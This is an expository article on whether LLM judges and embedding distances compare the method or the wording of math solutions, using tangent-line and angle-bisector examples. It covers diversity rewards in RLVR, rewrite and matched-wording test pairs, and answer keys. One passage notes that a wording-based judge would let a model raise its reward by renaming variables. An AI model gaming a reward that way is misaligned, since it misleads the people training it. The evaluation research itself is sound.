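# Testing whether LLM judges and embeddings compare the method or the wording of reasoning solutions

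## Why wording and method have to be tested separately

Most mathematics problems have more than one correct solution. Two correct solutions can use different ideas or express the same idea in different words, and researchers who build and study large language models (LLMs) often want software to tell these cases apart across thousands of solutions. They usually use a second LLM, which reads and sorts the solutions, or a numerical measure of the distance between two texts. Both work from the text alone, so phrasing can affect the results even when the researcher wants to compare only the mathematics. Measuring how much it does so requires experiments, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

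The *method* of a solution, which many papers call the "approach" or "strategy", is the mathematical idea it relies on. Its *wording* is everything about how it is written, including phrasing, symbols, order of presentation, layout and level of detail. For example, consider the problem of finding the c for which the line y = x + c touches the parabola y = x². Three short solutions all reach c = −1/4.

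> Text A: "Put f(x) = x² − x − c. The line touches the parabola when f has a double root. So the discriminant 1 + 4c is 0, and c = −1/4."

> Text A′: "Writing k for the intercept and t for the abscissa, a common point satisfies t² = t + k. Tangency means this quadratic has one solution only, hence 1 + 4k = 0. Therefore k = −1/4."

> Text B: "Put f(x) = x². The line touches the parabola where f has slope 1. So the derivative 2x is 1, x = 1/2, and c = 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4."

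Texts A and A′ share a method. Both set up a quadratic equation for the points where the line meets the parabola and require it to have a single root, so the discriminant (the quantity under the square root in the quadratic formula) must be zero. A′ uses different letters and never names the discriminant, but the computation is the same. Text B uses calculus. It equates the line's slope, 1, with the parabola's slope, 2x, to find the point of contact, which gives c. Yet A and B are worded more alike. They have the same opening and nearly the same second sentence, while A and A′ share only the ordinary words "the", "and", "a" and "has".

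### Judges, embeddings and cosine distance

A *strategy judge* is a language model prompted to say whether solutions use the same method, or to group them by method. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give their judge the problem and every attempted solution in a single query. The prompt tells it to identify the core idea of each attempt, group attempts that share an idea, and ignore differences in variable names, algebraic rearrangement and verbosity. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 similarly, but also tell it to merge groups when the distinction is doubtful. Given the three texts above, a working judge should group A with A′ and put B in its own group. However, a model may not follow the instruction to ignore variable names.

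An *embedding* is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a neural network computes from a text. The developers of such networks train them so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. To compare two solutions, one computes the cosine distance between their vectors:

d(A, B) = 1 − (E(A) · E(B)) / (‖E(A)‖ ‖E(B)‖)

Here E(A) is the vector for text A, the dot is the inner product, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers usually average the distance over all pairs in a set of solutions and call the result the set's diversity. A judge can group the solutions and give reasons, but an embedding provides only a number that someone has to interpret.

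### Why anyone compares solutions by method

Much of the demand comes from a side effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The model gets better at its first attempt, but its attempts also tend to become alike, and a second attempt by the same method often fails where the first one did. Hu and colleagues describe a model that settles early on a few dominant patterns of reasoning, so that pass@k (the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct) stalls or falls.

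Researchers want to measure how varied a model's solutions are. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) uses the average pairwise cosine distance between a model's answers to each question, and interprets a higher value as "a broader exploration of the solution space". That interpretation needs support, because measures of diversity can disagree. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports both embedding diversity and equation diversity for correct solutions. For one Qwen2.5 model, a training procedure listed as "Unlikely" lowered the equation score and raised the embedding score on all six benchmarks, compared with the untrained base model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the equation score fell from 0.59 to 0.41 while the embedding score rose from 0.03 to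 0.10. Readers can't tell from these scores whether training widened or narrowed the model's range of methods, because neither score comes with a demonstration that it tracks methods.

Separating wording from method matters more when the measure is part of the reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, add the diversity of whole solutions to the training signal, and one version of their method, as Lee and colleagues describe it, directly rewards low word overlap. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DSDR*, use embeddings. They halve the cosine distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, average it over the other attempts at the same problem, and give correct solutions a capped bonus that depends on the result. They assume that solutions which go in different directions have less similar embeddings. They also concede that two solutions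 can look alike but use different symbolic manipulations, or the reverse, so they combine the embedding distance with a second score, the share of a solution's formulas that occur in no other attempt. Unless the software first standardises the letters, this second score treats equations that differ only in their letters as different formulas. For example, once k replaces c and t replaces x, none of the equations in A occurs in A′.

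*Rewarding the Rare* multiplies a solution's training signal by 1/f^α, where f is the size of the group the judge puts it in and α is between 0 and 1, so that common methods count for less. Suppose A, A′ and B are the only correct attempts at the tangent problem, no wrong attempt shares a group with them, and α is 1. A judge that groups by method puts A with A′, so each gets a weight of 1/2 and B gets a weight of 1. A judge that groups by wording puts A with B, so A′ gets the weight of 1 instead, and the model learns to rename variables to increase its reward.

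Variety also helps after training, when a system generates many candidate solutions and has to choose one answer. *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that more diverse samples make this kind of search more effective. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of method by keeping the number of candidates fixed and varying only how many methods they covered, on problems known to have several. With 16 candidates from the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the most frequent answer as the final one, accuracy was 58.1% when all 16 followed one method and 64.9% when they were spread evenly over four. This is good evidence that variety of method is worth having, but it does not show that any tool can find that variety, because GPT-5.2 wrote the methods in advance and the smaller model only followed them. When GPT-4o-mini devised its own methods, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 69.8%.

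### What ordinary samples conceal

Solutions that use different methods normally differ in wording too. A calculus solution to the tangent problem will mention slopes and derivatives, while a solution through the discriminant will mention roots. They will usually also begin differently, define different functions and run to different lengths. A′ and B, for example, differ in method and in almost everything else, so a program that only counted shared words would correctly call them different without any access to the mathematics. This is a problem for the obvious way to check a measure, which is to collect solutions from a model, have people label which ones share a method, and see whether the measure gives larger distances to the pairs with different methods. A measure could pass that test by comparing only the wording.

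A measure can therefore succeed on such samples either because it responds to the method or because it responds to the wording, which changed at the same time. Collecting ten thousand more pairs of the same sort would make the estimated success rate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct. Lee and colleagues found that even simple word-overlap scores do well on sampled solutions when the contrast is between one method and two.

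*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses sentence embeddings to detect changes of method without checking whether they respond to changes of wording. The researchers trained a model to insert a marker wherever its reasoning changes direction, and rewarded it partly for the number of markers. To show that the markers stood at real changes of method, the paper argues that embeddings capture content rather than surface form, so segments that paraphrase the same reasoning should get similar vectors and segments that follow different methods should get dissimilar ones. The embedding distance between the text before and after a marker was larger than the distance across a random position, and the difference was statistically significant. But when a model switches from numerical trials to algebra, its vocabulary and symbols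 change too, so a crude comparison of words might well have shown the same jump. The test included no paraphrased segments and no word-overlap score, so it cannot show that the embeddings capture content rather than surface form.

Liang and colleagues had better evidence that the markers track changes of method. Two annotators read 100 of the model's solutions and judged that 83% of the markers stood at a real change. This supports their training procedure, but it doesn't show whether the embedding distance grew because the method changed or because the wording did.

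### Two kinds of pair that separate the explanations

Varying method and wording independently fixes this. Each can stay the same or change between two solutions, which gives four kinds of pair. The tangent problem has an example of each.

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | A and a copy of A with "Hence" in place of "So" | A and A′ |
| Different method | A and B | A′ and B |

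A measure that responds only to method and one that responds only to wording would both give a small difference for A and its near-copy, and a large difference for A′ and B. Ordinary samples consist mostly of these two kinds of pair, so they cannot tell the measures apart. The two informative cells of the design are A with A′ and A with B. For A and A′, the method measure would give a small difference and the wording measure a large one. For A and B, the results would be reversed.

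A *rewrite pair*, such as A and A′, is two texts of one solution that use the same method but different wording. A tool that labels them as different makes a *false split*. A *matched-wording pair*, such as A and B, is two correct solutions that use different methods but nearly the same words. A tool that labels them as the same makes a *false merge*. The misguided judge in the reward example made both errors. False splits make a model's output look more varied than it is, and in training they reward cosmetic changes. False merges hide real variety, so a rare method gets no extra reward and a search for varied candidates may discard it as a duplicate.

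A test needs both kinds of pair, because a judge that always answered "same" would be right on every rewrite pair, and one that always answered "different" would be right on every matched-wording pair. Distances can likewise be small or large for every pair, so the test has to check whether A is further from B than from A′. Both kinds of pair occur in ordinary model output. Lee and colleagues show a real case in which two discriminant solutions get a higher diversity score than a pair with different methods and similar notation. But ordinary output can't be relied on to contain enough of these pairs, so a test that controls the wording has to construct them.

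The design has precedents in work on shorter texts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for testing language models that borrows from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where testers change a program's input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. An invariance test in CheckList changes something irrelevant and expects the same output, while a directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Google's commercial sentiment classifier, for example, failed the invariance test 20.8% of the time when place names were switched in tweets to airlines. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) has since applied metamorphic testing to LLMs that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The precedent for matched wording is *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduced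 a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, built by swapping words and by translating sentences into German and back. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different trips. In an existing collection of questions from the website Quora, about 1,000 pairs had identical words, and 80% of those were paraphrases, so a model that assumed identical words meant identical meaning would usually have been right about them. BERT, then a leading language model, scored over 90% on the Quora pairs after training on them, but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised the second score to 85%. Such pairs are harder to build from solutions to mathematics problems. Swapping two city names yields another sensible sentence, but swapping two symbols in Text A will in most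 places produce a mistake rather than a second method.

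## Deciding which differences count as a different method

To count false splits and false merges, a researcher needs the correct answer for every pair. Those answers depend on a rule about how much two solutions must differ before they count as different methods. Even in the tangent problem, saying that A and A′ share a method and A and B do not assumes such a rule. The people who build judges have written different rules, so whether a tool's verdict is right depends on which rule the researcher uses.

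Lee and colleagues give an explicit definition. Two correct solutions follow different approaches if they "diverge meaningfully" along at least one of three dimensions:

- *Mathematical tools* are the techniques a solution uses, such as algebra or geometry.
- *Structural definitions* concern how the solver sets up the problem, for example by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly.
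- *Representational viewpoint* is the perspective the solver takes, such as coordinate geometry or synthetic geometry, which reasons from figures without coordinates.

This definition separates A from B, because B uses a derivative and A does not, but it is less clear about A and A′. A begins by defining an auxiliary function, f(x) = x² − x − c, while A′ substitutes one equation into the other and defines no function. An annotator who took the example of a structural difference literally would call these two methods, and a tool that split them would then be correct. Only the word "meaningfully" in the definition counts against this reading. Most mathematicians would ignore the function, because it only names the quadratic and the argument would be the same without it. But that requires judging what the function contributes to the argument, and the definition gives no test for that.

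### The rules in judges' prompts

Researchers mostly agree about what a judge should ignore. In *Distributional Clarity*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a judge compare two correct solutions at a time and tell it to disregard variable names, calculation order, verbosity and answer format. Lee and colleagues' prompt for grouping solutions has a similar list and adds algebraic tidying, checks of the result and equivalent reformulations of one idea.

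They agree less about what should count as a different method. For Sun and colleagues, two solutions share a method if they use "the same key theorems, formulas, or logical strategy". For example, they count enumerating every case and using a combinatorial formula as different methods, and likewise applying a specific theorem and spotting a pattern. *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Strategy Diversity in LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a decisive move, the reasoning that determines the form of the whole solution. This can be the opening insight or a late step that completes the argument.

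These rules can be hard to apply to real solutions. Lee and colleagues print six correct answers by one model to a problem that asks for the length of a line bisecting an angle of a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. All six start with the angle bisector theorem, which shows that this line cuts the opposite side into pieces of length 5 and 4. Four of them then put the numbers into a standard formula for the bisector's length. One uses Stewart's theorem, which gives the length of any line from a corner to the opposite side, and one uses the law of cosines. The six answers share one method if methods are classified by their first step, but use three if they are classified by the theorem that produces the final length. A mathematician could also defend two, because the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem.

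Some prompts include a default for doubtful cases. Lee and colleagues tell their judge to merge two solutions when in doubt, and to keep them together if one sentence can explain why both work. They added these instructions because, with simpler prompts, the judge had split solutions over notation, formatting and verification steps. Sun and colleagues ask for a yes or no and give no default. A judge that splits a doubtful pair therefore breaks Lee and colleagues' rule but may still be following Sun and colleagues' prompt.

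Lee and colleagues also use more than one rule. To select problems with at least three workable methods, they had GPT-5.2 propose several plans for each problem before they collected solutions. Under that prompt, a change of proof style, such as from a direct proof to a proof by contradiction, counts as a real difference, but a judge following the later prompt for grouping solutions might well treat the same change as a reformulation and group the two solutions together.

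The prompt for checking that the plans are distinct contains a "simplicity rule", which tells the judge to count every plan for a problem as the same approach if the problem needs only one standard condition. The discriminant condition is one of the prompt's examples, so the rule covers the tangent problem. A judge that followed the rule would correctly group A and B together. This is sensible when the purpose is to discard problems with little room for variety. But a researcher who used the same prompt to label matched-wording pairs would get an answer key in which A and B count as the same method.

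### A solution between two methods

A third solution to the tangent problem shows how much can depend on the rule.

> Text C: "Put f(x) = x² − x − c. The line touches the parabola when f has a double root. At a double root f′ is 0, so 2x − 1 = 0 and x = 1/2. Then f(1/2) = 0 gives c = −1/4."

The first two sentences are those of Text A. C then finds the double root with a derivative instead of the discriminant.

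There is a good case for merging C with A, because both turn tangency into the same algebraic condition, that x² − x − c has a double root, and differ only in how they check it. A polynomial has a double root exactly when it and its derivative are zero at the same point. Eliminating x from those two equations gives the condition that the discriminant is zero. C does this elimination by hand. It solves f′ = 0 to get x = 1/2, and substituting this into f = 0 gives −1/4 − c = 0. Multiplying by −4 gives 1 + 4c = 0, the equation A gets from the discriminant formula.

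One reason to count A and C as different methods is that C needs calculus, so a student who knows only the quadratic formula could write A but not C. C also finds the point of contact, which A never does, and its method works for more curves. If the parabola is replaced by the curve y = eˣ, there is no discriminant to compute, but setting f′ = 0 still gives x = 0 and then c = 1. C resembles B in these respects, and its central equation, 2x − 1 = 0, is the same as B's 2x = 1. Someone who groups solutions by their computations would put C with B.

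Applied to the tangent problem, the rules described above give these answers:

| Rule for calling two solutions different | A and A′ | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in tools, structure or viewpoint, read literally | Different | Different | Different |
| A substantial difference in these, merging when in doubt | Same | Different | Same |
| No shared key theorem, formula or strategy | Same | Different | Arguable |
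| A different decisive move | Same | Different | Arguable |
| As above, but one standard condition makes all plans the same | Same | Same | Same |

The "arguable" entries depend on which part of the solution the reader considers essential. A and C share a method if the essential part is requiring a double root, but not if it is the step that finds the root.

Text C also makes it hard to sort solutions into groups, because grouping assumes that if A matches C and C matches B, then A matches B. A lenient judge could reasonably match C with A because of the double root, and with B because of the derivative, but not match A with B. Sun and colleagues' procedure compares each new solution with the first member of each existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. It therefore finds one method if C comes first, since A and B both join C's group, but two if A and B come before C. A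 test made of separate pairs avoids this problem because it doesn't combine the verdicts.

### How far people agree

Lee and colleagues also measured how consistently people apply their definition. They took 20 problems from MATH, a large collection of competition problems, and formed four pairs of correct solutions for each, using only solutions they had read and found to have sound intermediate steps. They labeled two of the four pairs as sharing a method and two as using different methods. Without seeing these labels, two annotators from a pool of 17 then independently labeled each of the 80 pairs. The annotators were graduate students with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field.

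The two labels agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%). Annotators who labelled at random, using each answer half the time, would have agreed on about 50%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the annotators used both answers about equally often, kappa would be roughly (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

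Agreement also varied by subject. It was 91% for intermediate algebra, and 67% both for geometry and for counting and probability. Each problem had four pairs, so there were 4 disagreements among the 44 algebra pairs and 12 among the other 36. This large gap comes from only 11 algebra problems and 9 others, and a single awkward geometry problem could have produced four of the disagreements. Higher agreement on algebra is plausible, since an algebra solution often centres on a named technique, while a geometry solution may combine similar triangles, coordinates and a known formula, none of which is clearly the main method.

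To estimate how annotator disagreement affects an answer key, suppose every pair has a correct label and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 67% then implies an e of about 0.21, and agreement of 91% an e of about 0.05. A perfect measure would therefore match a single annotator on only about 79% of the geometry and counting pairs and 95% of the algebra pairs. If a measure scored 80% on geometry against one person's labels, readers could not tell from that score whether the measure had made any mistakes.

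Two careful annotators can disagree because they apply different rules, but the model treats disagreement as carelessness. Annotators judged whether two solutions used the same "high-level mathematical approach". Their instructions listed the three dimensions but left out the judge's list of differences to ignore and its instruction to merge in doubtful cases. One annotator could have counted an auxiliary function and a direct substitution as different approaches, as the instructions suggest, while another counted them as the same approach at a high level.

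Lee and colleagues settled the 16 disagreements themselves. This gave them a complete set of labels, but the labels for a fifth of the pairs reflect their own view of what counts as a different method. Their GPT-5.2 judge matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs, and that figure partly measures agreement with this view.

### Listing the methods in advance

Researchers can list the methods for each problem and ask which one a solution uses, instead of comparing solutions directly. Yang and colleagues did this for 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. They collected human solutions from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics, and sorted them into 217 methods, an average of 2.7 per problem. Each problem has its own list because a label such as "casework" can describe quite different reasoning in different problems.

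A list of methods makes many decisions explicit. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. Yang and colleagues list two methods. The first uses the fact that every tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. The second splits the towers by the colour of the unused cube and adds 280, 420 and 560. According to a note, a generating function, which represents the choices as terms of a polynomial, counts as the second method because it encodes the same cases. When GPT-5.4 started from all 3⁸ colourings and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour, the coders also assigned that solution to the second method. A judge looking for shared theorems and formulas might have called it a third method, since this technique, inclusion–exclusion, has its own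 name and formula, but the list at least lets readers see which decision the coders made.

Two people who separately coded 30 problems agreed closely, with 93.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.865. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80% in Lee and colleagues' study, because the coders first aligned their provisional labels into a set of slots for each problem and agreed whenever both marked a slot as present or both marked it as absent. Each problem had six slots, 180 in total, but the final lists average fewer than three methods, so many of the agreements were probably on slots that both coders had marked as absent.

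Assigning new solutions to the finished lists was harder. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, assigned the same label to 85.4% of 924 model-written solutions. Human coders reviewed 261 of the solutions on which the models agreed, and gave the same label to 84.7% of them and a different label to the other 40 or so.

Some of the published labels are also debatable. One problem asks for the area of the hexagon where two triangles overlap. GPT-5.4 solved it once by cutting three corners off a triangle, and once by adding three small triangles to a central one. Yang and colleagues classify the first solution as decomposition into standard shapes and the second as a geometric transformation. But the second solution doesn't transform anything, and they give a central triangle plus three others as an example of decomposition.

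The lists were also incomplete. The four models under study produced 50 valid methods that were missing from them, and the researchers revised some of the lists after seeing model solutions. Such revision is reasonable when the aim is to describe what models do. But in a test of a judge, the researcher should finish the list before seeing any of the judge's verdicts, because those verdicts may otherwise influence the answer key used to grade it.

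Yang and colleagues' coding scheme has two features that would help any such test. Coders can answer "uncertain" when a solution is too vague or fits several methods, and they record whether the reasoning is valid separately from which method it uses. This separation is needed because a model can reach the right answer through a mistake. In Sun and colleagues' study, models that gained less from reinforcement learning appeared to use more methods, but invented steps and accidentally correct answers were being counted as separate methods. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found something similar when they trained models on eight mathematics problems. An LLM judge rated a Llama model's responses as more diverse than those of Qwen models, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning supported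 the answer.

### Drawing up an answer key

The first step is to write the rule down before running any measure. It should state which differences between solutions count as a different method, which to ignore and what to do in doubtful cases. A general definition will not settle every case, so the rule also needs decisions about particular problems, like the note on generating functions. For the tangent problem, it should specify whether finding a double root by calculus is a separate method from using the discriminant. Annotators and judges should receive the same text, because otherwise a disagreement between them may only reflect different instructions.

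Next, someone should check that every solution is valid, and at least two people should label each pair independently, without knowing which label its creator intended. They should be able to answer "unclear". More labels per pair make the clear cases more trustworthy. If potential labelers are evenly divided on a pair, two of them will agree half the time, making the pair seem clear, while four will all agree only one time in eight.

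The main score should use only the pairs on which all annotators agreed, with results for the contested pairs reported separately. Suppose a measure is right on 58 of the 64 pairs that Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed about, or 91%. Its score over all 80 pairs could be anywhere from 72.5% to 92.5%, depending on how someone labels the 16 contested pairs, and readers couldn't see that from a single figure for the whole set.

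Dropping the contested pairs also raises algebra's share, from 44 of the 80 pairs in this set (55%) to 40 of the 64 clear ones (62.5%). A measure that handles algebra well and geometry badly would therefore score higher on the clear pairs, so the main score should come with separate results for each subject.

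## Rewriting a solution while keeping its method

Text A′ differs from Text A in its letters, equations and phrasing, so if a judge called them different methods, we couldn't tell which of these changes caused the error. A set of rewrite pairs should therefore begin with versions that each change one thing. *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions* (2023) applies this principle to derivations placed in a prompt, where each intervention should ideally alter a single aspect of the text. For example, the researchers renamed every symbol in one set of derivations and swapped the two sides of every equation in another.

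### One type of edit at a time

Five types of edit cover most of what counts as wording. Here is Text A after each of them:

| Edit | Text A after the edit |
|---|---|
| Renaming | "Write k for c and put g(t) = t² − t − k. The line touches the parabola when g has a double root. So the discriminant 1 + 4k is 0, and k = −1/4." |
| Equation form | "Put f(x) = x² − x − c. The line touches the parabola when f has a double root. So the discriminant (−1)² − 4(−c) is 0, and c = −1/4." |
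| Reordering | "Put f(x) = x² − x − c. Its discriminant is 1 + 4c. The line touches the parabola when f has a double root. So the discriminant is 0, and c = −1/4." |
| Rephrasing | "Let f(x) = x² − x − c. Tangency occurs exactly when f has a repeated root. Hence the discriminant 1 + 4c vanishes, giving c = −1/4." |
| Format and length | "f(x) = x² − x − c. Tangent ⇔ double root ⇔ 1 + 4c = 0 ⇔ c = −1/4." |

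The rule behind the answer key should already list all five as differences to ignore.

Software can change the form of equations in many ways without a language model. *A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers* (2023) used SymPy, a free computer algebra program, to swap the sides of equations and rename their symbols. *MAMUT* (2025) describes a system that parses a formula into a tree of operations, edits the tree and converts it back into a formula, for example replacing a² with a·a. Such a program won't drop a minus sign while copying, as a language model might.

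Text A leaves little room for reordering, but the angle bisector problem from Lee and colleagues leaves more. In its triangle ABC, AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the bisector from C meets AB at D. One solution gets AD = 5 from the angle bisector theorem and cos A = 3/5 from the law of cosines. It then uses both in the law of cosines for triangle ACD, so CD² = 225 + 25 − 90 = 160. The steps that find AD and cos A can come in either order because neither uses the other's result. The calculation of CD has to come last, so only two of the six possible orders work.

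Rephrasing needs a language model, and it is safest when the model can't change the formulas. *reWordBench* (2025), a test of the models that score LLM answers, uses free paraphrase only outside mathematics and code, which get specially designed edits. One of its general edits converts text to speech and back, and in one example this changed "sharks" to "sharps". That error does little harm in a list of sea animals, but a similar one in a formula would change the mathematics. To prevent this, a researcher can replace each formula with a numbered placeholder, have the model rephrase the surrounding sentences, and put the formulas back. A program can check that each placeholder appears exactly once and in its original order.

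Lee and colleagues have a prompt that could be used to generate rewrites that differ in format and length. The model is told to write three complete solutions to a problem, all by the same method. One has numbered steps with plain explanations, one consists mostly of equations with short labels, and one is verbose, with intuition and all the intermediate algebra. The model is also told not to comment on the formats, which is useful here because a judge could otherwise infer the answer from a remark about writing style. Each response yields three rewrite pairs. The prompt starts from a problem rather than an existing solution, so anyone who wants to rewrite a particular solution has to add it to the prompt.

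Lee and colleagues wrote this prompt to produce training data. Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 problems with it and with a companion prompt for three different methods. They kept a problem only if all six solutions were correct. That filter doesn't establish that the three formats share a method, so the output needs a further check before it can serve as a test.

### Renaming with guarantees

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables and parameters in all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3 model proposed each new name, and a program rejected any name that already belonged to another symbol in the problem. The map from old names to new ones is one-to-one, so two symbols never merge, and constants such as π and e keep their names. Since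 no equation or step changes, the renamed text is mathematically equivalent to the original by construction.

They made four versions of each problem, with names from four families. One problem concerns a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, and asks which shape has the largest volume for a given surface area. Its symbols become:

| Family | Volume V | Radius r | Altitude h | Surface area S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
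| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude | surfacearea |
| Unrelated words | calendar | monument | daybreak | landscape |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depthvalue | corevolume |
| Random letters | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | asdfghjk |

Hao and colleagues built these versions to test whether models can still solve a problem after its symbols change. They did not test measures that compare solutions, but they also applied each map to the reference solution, so the original and renamed solutions form a rewrite pair that differs only in its symbols. The four families and 1,051 problems give 4,204 such pairs.

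Renaming symbols in a solution can make it inconsistent with the problem statement. The buoy problem avoids this because its statement contains no symbols. The tangent problem names c, so a solution that mentions only k will seem to answer a different question. Renaming c in the statement too would make the original solution inconsistent instead, because a judge sees both solutions under one statement. The rewrite should therefore state the change, as "Write k for c" does, or rename only symbols that the solution itself introduced.

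The choice of family affects what a failure means. Unrelated words and random letters remove the hints that conventional symbols give, while misleading names add false ones. If c were renamed "slope" in Text A, the solution would end with "the discriminant 1 + 4·slope is 0, and slope = −1/4", and its vocabulary would be closer to the calculus in Text B. A measure that treated this version as a new method would be responding to the name. But hardly anyone writes like this, so the failure wouldn't show how often names mislead the measure on ordinary solutions. Replacing x with t is a milder but more realistic test.

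### When a renamed symbol has another meaning

Renaming a variable can introduce a letter that already has a conventional meaning. If c became e in Text A, the solution would contain the equation 1 + 4e = 0, which is false if e is the base of natural logarithms. The letters i and d cause similar problems in solutions with complex numbers or derivatives. A list of reserved names prevents these clashes, and it should also include every symbol in the problem statement and the solution.

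Renaming a variable can also change ordinary words by mistake. In one Putnam problem from 1989, Hao and colleagues renamed the parameter a to "coefalpha". Their program replaced every whole-word match, including the article "a", and produced the phrase "coefalpha randomly chosen point". A program can also miss names it should change. Standard whole-word matching treats adjacent digits and letters as one word, so a program that renamed c to k would miss the c in "4c", and one that renamed corner A of a triangle would miss the A in "AB". Editing a parsed formula, as in *MAMUT*, avoids the problems with "4c" and the article, but names of line segments and angles need a separate rule.

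Reversing the map and comparing the result with the original catches merged names and any other changes a model made, but it misses both of the errors just described. Turning "coefalpha" back into "a" also restores the article, and the c left in "4c" already matches the original. The program should therefore also confirm that no old name remains in the formulas and that the words outside them are unchanged, apart from any declaration of new names.

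When a language model does the renaming, it should also return a list of its replacements, so that a program can apply the list to the original and check that the result matches the model's text. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for theorem statements in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The model may change only the names of variables and hypotheses, and it returns the original statement, the renamed statement and the list of replacements.

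### Reorderings that break a dependency

Before reordering a solution, the researcher has to split it into steps and note which earlier results each step uses. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) has reasonable splitting rules to start from, which favor line breaks and other structural marks over cues in the language and forbid splitting inside a formula. The steps can then go in any order that keeps each one after the results it uses.

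A program can detect a broken dependency if a symbol appears before its definition. The break is harder to notice when every sentence is still true. For example, a reordered Text A might begin "Let c = −1/4. Then the discriminant 1 + 4c is 0, so f has a double root and the line touches the parabola." This checks an answer instead of finding it, and doesn't rule out other values of c.

Software can list the dependencies, but not yet reliably enough to use the list unchecked. In *Explorable Proofs* (2026), a language model writes a Lean version of a proof, and a coding agent compares what Lean has established before and after each step. On one proof, this procedure recovered 19 of 22 dependencies. A program that relied on that list might allow a swap that one of the three missing dependencies rules out. The procedure can also fail when the written proof and the Lean proof use different strategies.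 Most solutions to competition problems are short enough for a person to check the list by hand.

### Rewrites that change or repair the argument

The law-of-cosines solution to the bisector problem shows why a correct final answer is weak evidence that a rewrite kept the method. A model asked to shorten it might instead use the right angle at B, which follows from 9² + 12² = 15². Since DB is 4, Pythagoras' theorem in triangle CBD gives CD² = 12² + 4² = 160. This answer is right, but the rewrite no longer uses the law of cosines. A judge that called the two solutions different could well be correct, but scoring against the answer key would still count its verdict as a false split.

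*ProofFlow* (2025) describes similar shortcuts in software that translates written proofs into formal ones. The software may prove a step directly from the theorem's initial conditions instead of from the previous result, as the original proof does. The paper proposes recording the dependencies in the original proof and letting the software use only those results at each step. The same precaution would work for rewriting a solution. The model would get one step at a time, with only the facts that step uses. The last step of the bisector solution uses AC = 15, AD = 5 and cos A = 3/5, so the model wouldn't get the length BC, which the shortcut needs.

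A model may also correct a mistake without mentioning it. Two of the six bisector solutions that Lee and colleagues print place the right angle at A instead of B. The mistake is harmless because no later step relies on it. But if a rewrite corrected it, the two texts would differ in validity as well as in wording, and a judge might react to that. It is better to start from solutions without mistakes and to instruct the model to stop and report any problem it finds. Lee and colleagues give a similar instruction when a model has to follow a given plan. The model must report a mismatch if a step is invalid or unclear, and may not improvise another strategy.

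*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) checks for both kinds of change by prompting a language model to compare each part of a rewritten proof with the original in a separate query. The model looks for non-trivial arguments that the rewrite dropped, new arguments or repairs, and misreadings of the original's logic. The prompt tells it not to judge whether the original is correct. This matters because a model checking correctness would probably approve of a repair.

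A graded scale helps when a rewrite changes only part of the method. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 to score how well formal versions of proofs from Euclid's *Elements* keep the structure of the originals. A proof scores 2 if its broad strategy is recognisable but important dependencies are missing, reversed or replaced. The shortcut through Pythagoras' theorem fits that description fairly well, since it still begins with the angle bisector theorem. The top score requires the same construction order, so a researcher would have to waive that condition for reordered solutions.

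The judge under test should not check its own rewrite pairs. If GPT-5.2 discarded every rewrite that it judged to have changed the method, it would keep only pairs it had already accepted as using the same method. Its rate of false splits would then look close to zero, however badly it handled wording. A person or a different model should check the pairs, preferably by comparing the steps.

### Equation forms that bring in a new viewpoint

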